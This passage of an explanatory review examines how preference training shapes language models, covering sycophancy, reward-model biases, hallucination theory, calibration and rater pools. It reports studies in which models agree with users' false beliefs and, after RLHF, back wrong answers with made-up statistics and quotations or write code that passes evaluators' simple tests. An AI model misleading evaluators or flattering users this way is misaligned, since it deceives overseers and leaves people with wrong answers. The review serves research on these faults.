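But the people in the experiment mostly disliked jargon when nothing else changed. The most likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary data comes along with detail or expertise, which raters value, so the reward model learns to favour jargon as well. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The critics' claim therefore needs a small correction, because preference training can also teach a style that raters don't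 like if it often accompanied the answers they chose.

The study did not train a language model against these reward models, so it shows what they would encourage, not what a trained model does. Model judges also supplied some of Skywork's labels, so part of the bias towards lists and jargon may not come from human raters. A related problem, directly relevant to overconfidence, is that reward models give higher rewards to answers that state a high confidence score.

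### Telling users what they want to hear

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more than any other feature. They usually call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five general-purpose assistants, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

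To see whether raters encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected which answer raters chose. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the strongest effects, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

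A second test used 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers with no internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This fits the critics' account well, because raters are least able to check replies about the hardest misconceptions.

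The evidence from training was more mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often and were less often changed to match the user's beliefs. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

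### When training amplifies agreement

A later theoretical result helps explain why the effects went both ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who holds a false belief and a model that agrees with it in a share p of its answers. At the exact optimum, that share changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. The warfarin example is a special case where confident wording replaces agreement. If p is 0.5, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 7.4, then Z is 4.2 and the change is 0.38, so the share rises from 50% to 88%.

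The sign of the change depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀, so training reduces agreement with false beliefs when corrections receive higher rewards. The factor p × (1 − p) limits the size of the change, so training has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a given falsehood. The same reward gap would raise agreement from 1% to about 7%.

Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of an exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can determine which kind of answer becomes more common. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 0.5. Corrections score higher on average, but with β at 0.1 the agreeing answers would still rise from half of all answers to about three quarters. Almost all of that share would come from the high-scoring 5%, which are unusually persuasive falsehoods.

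Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of questions. They then optimised a general-purpose model's answers against these scores by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the one that scored highest. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

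They also suggest that the problem should be worse when the person asking the question also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the mistake. This is still a conjecture, but it would matter to a clinic that trained its model on its own patients' ratings.

The main evidence against the critics comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, and that earlier studies often failed to separate this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer validated the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The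 gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but with ties excluded, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, compared with 55% in the worked example. Their better argument is that the preference was often largest where the user was right, and agreement deserves a reward in those cases. Where the user was wrong, the results varied between datasets. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap favoured validation by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but went against it by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The instructions, questions and people all differed between the three, so it's hard to say which of them caused the variation. The study also doesn't rule out the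 critics' mechanism, since a model rewarded mostly for apt agreement may still learn to agree in general.

The team trained a model on another language model's judgements rather than on those human labels. It picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. The instructions emphasising social harmony told the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a general-purpose Llama model with 3 billion parameters agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The gap appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

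An effect of three points is small, given that the instructions were selected to produce it. It supports the critics' view of the direction of change, but it is also a good reason not to read the 88% as a forecast.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A model could become more sycophantic or more assertive while its errors stayed easy to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors become harder for people to spot after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models with SFT and then PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

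For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. For programming, the reward approximated human judgement by going to programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
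|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. In the second row, evaluators who had to pick the right answer from two were wrong more than half the time.

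RLHF made the models' errors harder to find but not much rarer, and comments from the evaluators suggest how. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before it, its evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards the model backed wrong answers with plausible statistics and made-up quotations, and argued for them consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass.

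The conditions favoured this result. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read it properly, and ten minutes for a program. Both models had 7 billion parameters and are now old, and neither was a medical or legal model. But the time limits are not unrealistic for paid raters, and most evaluators did worse at judging the models' output after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the change.

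### Sycophancy in medical models

There is more evidence that specialised models are sycophantic than there is of the cause. *EchoBench* (2025) measures how often biased prompts sway models that answer questions about medical images. Most of the models it covers, including medical models, were swayed more than 60% of the time. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best proprietary model, and 59% for GPT-4.1, though both have long since been superseded. Because these rates come from finished models, they can't show which stage of training produced the sycophancy.

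Some inappropriate agreement doesn't come from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, such agreement rose in all 14 general-purpose models they tried, by about 7 points on average. The profiles were artificial, but the finding is a reason for caution in services that give the model a patient's background along with the question.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy, and its main criticism is that studies don't ask people whether they perceive the answers as sycophantic. Some developers also use preference training to help reduce sycophancy. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO meant to do this in clinical conversations about autism. This is mathematically possible, since the same training strengthens a preference for answers that correct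 the user if the labels contain one.

### Would better raters or checked labels break the link?

Defenders of preference training can accept most of this and blame the labels. They can argue that if raters knew more, or if someone checked the answers first, raters would no longer use an answer's style to judge whether it is true.

The critics' own experiments largely support this for checked labels. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted grew far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On programming tasks, evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether the code worked. The reading model's arguments remained unconvincing, because the reward covered only its choice of answer, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A clinic might accept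 this, since an unpersuasive explanation at least prompts the reader to check.

Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal one that always prefers the truth. They sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the answer each reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the Claude 2 reward model and about 25% with the ideal one. In the ideal model's 25%, presumably none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so better preference labels would not have helped.

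Correct labels can also repair existing preference data. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started from the same Skywork collection and had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or not. Whenever the chosen answer contained a hallucination and the rejected one did not, they swapped the two. They also gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven general-purpose models, while the corrected version produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. GPT-4o-mini also scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, provides some independent support. The largest model's accuracy on one of its multiple-choice measures rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

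The case for better raters is weaker. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were told to look facts up but still missed most of the errors in authoritative text. One of the reward models used by Wen and colleagues was based on judgments from people with no time limit, and training on it misled evaluators about as much as training on quick public votes. Neither group were specialists, so these results don't show how a panel of pharmacists would judge the warfarin pair. But they do suggest that telling raters to take care, or giving them more time, isn't enough.

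A model can learn to favour length and jargon even from labels that contain no mistakes, if the right answers in the training data also happen to be longer or more technical. The remedy is to make the two answers in each pair differ only in the fault, as the teams that planted single errors in medical captions and regulations did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried something similar on reward models, adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to be wordy, vague or full of jargon. The models' disagreement with human judges fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon.

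The rate for sycophancy didn't fall, and if anything rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had favoured agreement no more than people did, so training them against it overcorrected. Vagueness is nearly always a fault, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and labellers need to know the answer to judge that correctly.

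## The view that the fault lies in pretraining and in how models are scored

Some researchers argue that a model gets many of its biases and its tendency to invent facts from pretraining, rather than from the preference labels, where both defenders and critics of preference training look for the cause. They say these faults persist because developers score models with tests that reward guessing and ignore confidence. If they are right, a clinic could hire ideal raters and still end up with a biased model that invents facts.

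### Values that come with the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the modified model on raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's values persist after this training.

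They tested ten leading open reward models, some based on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3. Each model ranked a long list of possible answers to 54 variants of a question, half like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled and validated. One covers agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship), and the other covers five moral concerns, such as care and authority.

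The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of the reward models, yet their top answers were variations of "Love" for the one based on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one based on Llama.

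The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B show the same split in the probabilities they give to these words. Christian and colleagues also compared the two families using DPO's formula for the reward, β log(π / π₀) plus a constant, with a Gemma model as the reference model π₀ and a Llama model as the trained model π. This gives the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. They then reduced the weight of words that neither model was likely to use. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

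### The same preference data, different reward models

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the collection in which Bharadwaj and colleagues had found a bias towards lists and jargon. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then held steady without closing.

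The gap shrank as the number of pairs from a second collection rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even that many were not enough for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its values too.

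The study used one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, which are very different from medical advice, and it did not train a language model against the reward models to see how its answers changed. The training runs also started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had already put through their own preference training, rather than from the pretrained versions. Pretraining is still the most likely origin of the split between the two, because the split appears in the pretrained versions.

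Still, getting enough data is a problem for specialised models. *ClinAlign* had about 7,000 pairs, and at the rate it paid physicians, 100,000 would cost more than $200,000. The base model's influence probably persists because preference pairs only determine the scores of answers similar to those in the pairs, while other scores depend on what the base model had already learned. A reward model trained on balanced feedback can therefore still be biased.

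The base model also affects the outcome through the reference model π₀. Suppose the clinic's model gives the reassuring reply about ibuprofen 80% of the time before preference training, and raters split evenly between the reassuring and the cautious reply. The reward gap is then 0, and the exact solution leaves the model at 80%. To reach 50%, the cautious reply would need a higher reward by β × log 4. With β at 0.1, that takes only 53% of raters choosing the cautious reply, but with β at 0.5 it takes two thirds. DPO also uses a reference model, so it has the same problem.

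Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, such as favouring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained copies of two general-purpose models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on either the model's own set of example instructions and answers or the other model's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared training examples.

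These examples, which were for imitation and involved no preference judgements, also changed the biases a great deal. One test measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument. Both base models scored close to 0, while their developers' fine-tuned versions scored 0.50 for T5 and −0.32 for OLMo. The bias was hardly visible before fine-tuning, so "planted in pretraining" can only mean that the base model influences which biases later training brings out.

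### Why pretrained models invent facts

The best-known argument about hallucination comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even when every training document is true. They start from the idea that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can sort this pile. If E is the number of plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

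error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own text exceeds the 1/E threshold and how often the training text does. It is a crude measure of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

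Suppose, for example, that the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model has to name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false. It is right about the false half of the examples and wrong about the true half, an error rate of 50%. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0, and the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of a model guessing at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

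Models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it lacks using a method due to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their theorem subtracts some corrections from that figure, and the main one is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with a hundred million.

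The warning about warfarin and ibuprofen appears in many documents, so a pretrained model should rarely get it wrong. The model is more likely to be wrong about an interaction between warfarin and a rarely used drug, which may appear in a single case report. Specialised fields have many facts that appear in so few documents, which suggests that models make more errors there, though the theorem doesn't measure how common such facts are in medicine or law.

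*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the basic relationship with simulations in which hallucination rises roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Repeating about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. This agrees with the formula, in which a larger δ allows a lower error rate, and means that low hallucination can conflict with good calibration in this narrow sense.

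The theory covers only some of the errors that matter to a doctor or lawyer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework treats as true only what the documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The later version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training data contain no errors, so it leaves out false medical claims that a model has learned from the web. The theory also has difficulty explaining invented references. Publications are usually mentioned several times online, so few of them should be facts that appear only once, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing such details.

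Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished model. The proof applies only to models that stay close to the calibration that pretraining produces, and later training can teach a model to say "I don't know".

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that models keep guessing because developers choose between them by accuracy. On most tests a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 on average, more than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so "I don't know" is the better choice.

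In general, if a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t. The table gives the average score for an answer, compared with 0 for "I don't know":

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
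| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a test does not penalise wrong answers, even a wild guess never scores worse than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer.

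Researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. When each wrong answer was penalised by 1 point, however, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

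Telling the models about the penalty made them decline more often, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by declining every question. This is good evidence that they were overconfident and that changing the instructions does not fix the problem.

The experiment involved no training, so it can't show that accuracy scores made these models guess. It shows that the scores would discourage a developer from adopting a fix. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, in a plain-language summary, acknowledges that evaluations only encourage guessing and do not directly cause hallucinations.

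The argument about scoring applies to preference training more closely than its supporters acknowledge, because a preference judgement is itself a score. In the ratings collected by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered scores more than factual errors did. Ratings like these give a model an even stronger incentive to guess than an accuracy test does. But preference pairs can also add the penalty for wrong answers that accuracy tests lack, as they did in the Australian legal study.

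### Calibration that nobody reports

The corresponding argument about confidence is that calibration gets worse because developers don't measure it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of tests, but none gave a calibration score, although OpenAI had included one in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

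Two models that are each right 90% of the time get the same score on an accuracy leaderboard, even if only one of them is less confident when it is wrong. The argument is that training improves what developers measure, so a property that nobody measures can get worse. Calculating a calibration score requires only a confidence level for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right, and most tests with definite answers already provide the judgement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, and reviewers to treat missing calibration scores as a flaw. They concede that nobody has settled how to define confidence or correctness for long, open-ended answers, the kind that patients and lawyers mostly get.

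The choice of measure would matter because developers would then train for it. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to game than ECE. The model in the earlier example of 100 medical questions has a Brier score of 0.233 (lower is better). Giving every answer 69% confidence improves the score to 0.214. Lowering only the 95% answers to 75% instead improves it more, to 0.209. Either change reduces ECE to 0.

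Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran no new experiments for their position paper, and a company may have scores that it left out of its public report. More importantly, they accept that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration. A lack of measurement can explain why developers didn't fix the damage, but something else must have caused it.

### What changed after pretraining

The same objection applies to the argument from pretraining. A model has had the same pretraining before and after preference training, so pretraining alone can't explain a difference between the two versions. OpenAI's own plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it, and ordinary DPO made most of the models tested by Chaduvula and colleagues hallucinate more. Preference training can also improve a model, and Kalai and colleagues themselves list RLHF among the methods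 that reduce hallucination.

Sycophancy offers a more detailed test. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and finished versions of five general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong suggestion, a distracting fact or a made-up earlier answer from the assistant. They counted how often each model switched from a correct answer on the plain question to the wrong answer in the cue. The finished version of Llama 3.1 8B did so about 5,950 times and the pretrained version 11 times. In three of the other four families, the pretrained version switched less than 4% as often as the finished one. These are counts rather than rates, so a pretrained model that got fewer plain questions right had fewer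 chances to switch, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

The pretrained models might already have had the tendency without it affecting their answers, as Itzhak and colleagues suppose for cognitive biases. Gupta and colleagues checked this by trying to predict, from a pretrained model's internal activity, on which questions its finished version would change its answer. In those four families, adding the cue improved the prediction by only 0.01 to 0.09 in AUROC. In the finished models, the equivalent signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. So there was a trace of the tendency after pretraining, but most of it came from later training.

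Qwen 2.5 was the exception: its pretrained version switched more often than the finished one. Its developers had used earlier finished models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, which may have passed on the tendency to switch, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. When pretraining data come partly from models that have already had preference training, a fault in the pretrained model may have started with the raters used to train those earlier models.

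Comparing pretrained and finished models still doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. Gupta and colleagues examined the stages individually and found that the largest jump in following the cues, from 5.3% to 57.7%, came at SFT. This form of sycophancy therefore comes mostly from SFT rather than from pretraining or the raters' preferences.

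## Do the biases of a narrow feedback pool reach the model?

A clinic can do little about its base model's pretraining, but it can choose its raters, the people or models whose judgements train the model. Together, the raters form the feedback pool, which is often narrow. In the triage experiment by Savage and colleagues, it was one physician. A narrow pool biases the model only if its members' preferences differ from other people's and training passes that difference on.

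### Two groups and one reward

Suppose the clinic's model can give the right advice about warfarin and ibuprofen in two ways. Answer 1 opens with a sentence of sympathy, while answer 2 goes straight to the warning. Patients in group A prefer answer 1 in 70% of cases, and patients in group B prefer it in 10%. If group A supplies 80% of the ratings, the whole pool prefers answer 1 in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of cases. If each group supplies half, the figure is 40%.

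The reward model receives the question and the answer but no information about the rater, so it fits one reward gap for the whole pool. The gap is log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32 with the first pool and log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 with the second. When β is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of answer 1 by about 25 in the first case and by 0.017 in the second. A model that started with even odds would then give answer 1 about 96% of the time with the first pool and 2% with the second.

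| Group A's share of the ratings | Pool prefers answer 1 | Trained model gives it, β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2% | 31% |
| 60% | 46% | 17% | 42% |
| 70% | 52% | 69% | 54% |
| 80% | 58% | 96% | 66% |

The answer the model gives more often changes when group A's share of the ratings passes two thirds, because the pool is evenly split at that point. Near it, a modest change in recruitment has a large effect. If both groups prefer the same answer, the mix hardly matters. For example, if group B had preferred answer 1 in 60% of cases, the model would have given that answer more than 99% of the time with either pool at the lower β.

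A balanced pool of raters doesn't produce an even-handed model either. Group A prefers the sympathetic opening in 70% of cases, but the model would use it in only 2%. Balanced recruitment changes which group loses out. The clinic would need a higher β or a model that adapts to the person asking to accommodate both groups' preferences.

These figures assume full optimisation, and few real groups are as far apart as 70% and 10%. Measuring how much the raters' identity matters in practice requires training models on feedback from different groups and comparing the results.

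### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, ran this experiment on general-purpose models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Every question was about gender. The answers came from an open model without safety filters, which was sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

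Some groups rated the same kinds of answer differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so where a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man had about a 45% chance. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Only seven of the 70 group differences in the analysis were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the seven were too strong to attribute to chance.

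The team then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for both groups in a comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) |
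| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) |
| Female rather than male | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |

The judge marked emotional awareness as present or absent, so the first difference means that about five more answers in every hundred showed it. Toxicity was scored from 0 to 1. The raters' identity therefore affected the models, but the effects were small and appeared only in the quality that the raters had scored. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on liberal or White raters' scores for emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity. With main effects this small, though, a weak spill-over would have been hard to detect.

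In all three comparisons, the more lenient group of raters produced the model that scored worse. Conservative and Black raters gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Men were less likely to call an answer toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. A likely reason is that lenient raters approve of answers that stricter raters would reject, so training holds the model to a lower standard. Ali and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the results are a reason not to predict a model's bias from its raters' average scores.

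The comparisons on emotional awareness are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard. It agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but if its standard is closer to the one that liberal and White raters use, the models trained on their ratings would score higher for that reason. In a fairer test, Black and White raters would judge the answers of both models.

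The training sets were also small. The survey had 138 Black participants, each of whom rated five answers, so the comparison by ethnicity could have used at most 690 ratings per group. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. Their toxicity ratings reached only 0.33 to 0.44 on a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rater's sex or politics is apparently a weak predictor of how that person will rate a given answer.

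### What majority voting discards

Most answers in the survey had about three raters, and in 85% of cases the raters disagreed. Developers often settle such disagreements by majority vote before training. Ali and colleagues compared majority voting with four alternatives, again using DPO on the seven models, and measured how much each method reduced toxicity from its level before training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
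|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the difference between female and male raters. So on this measure, how the team combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' sex. A majority vote was barely better than using only one rater.

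Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information that voting discards. But some of the gap may come from differences in the amount of data. Keeping every rating left 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers, whereas a majority vote leaves one label per answer and the unanimity rule discards most answers. The poor result for unanimous answers is therefore weak evidence about consensus itself.

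But averaging also leaves only one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The likely reason is that an average, unlike a majority vote, reflects how strongly a rater objects. If one rater strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and two are neutral, the majority label is "neutral", but the average rounds to "agree". The team found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than the same ratings converted to yes or no (−0.242 against −0.198), which fits this explanation.

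Voting may also hide that people would accept several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer who keeps only the more popular answer discards one that many Malaysians consider right.

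To see how common this is, the researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants to rate language models' answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three answers, and three participants rated them, accepting as many as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three raters accepted them. One of the three answer positions came first on only 14 questions but had majority support on 73.

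Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support, so the observed 79% can't show that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural points of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for instance, two of the three raters accepted an answer that discussed the tension between national identity and business custom, although a more practical answer came first. But Chua and colleagues present only a few such cases, and they did not train a model on the ratings.

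RLHF can amplify raters' modest preference for the answer 1957 over 1963 until the model almost always says 1957. When raters are evenly split, it leaves the balance between the two answers unchanged.

Whether a developer should preserve a disagreement between raters depends on what they disagree about. Some patients want sympathy and others want brevity, and both preferences are legitimate. But a rater who prefers an answer that says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin is mistaken, and averaging in that rating would make the model's advice worse.

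### Dialect

A pool can also be narrow in the language it covers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 general-purpose reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software to convert the questions and answers in 1,843 preference pairs from mainstream American English into African American Language. Speakers of the dialect had checked most of the conversion rules in earlier work. The conversion was meant to preserve meaning, so the better answer in each pair should have stayed the same.

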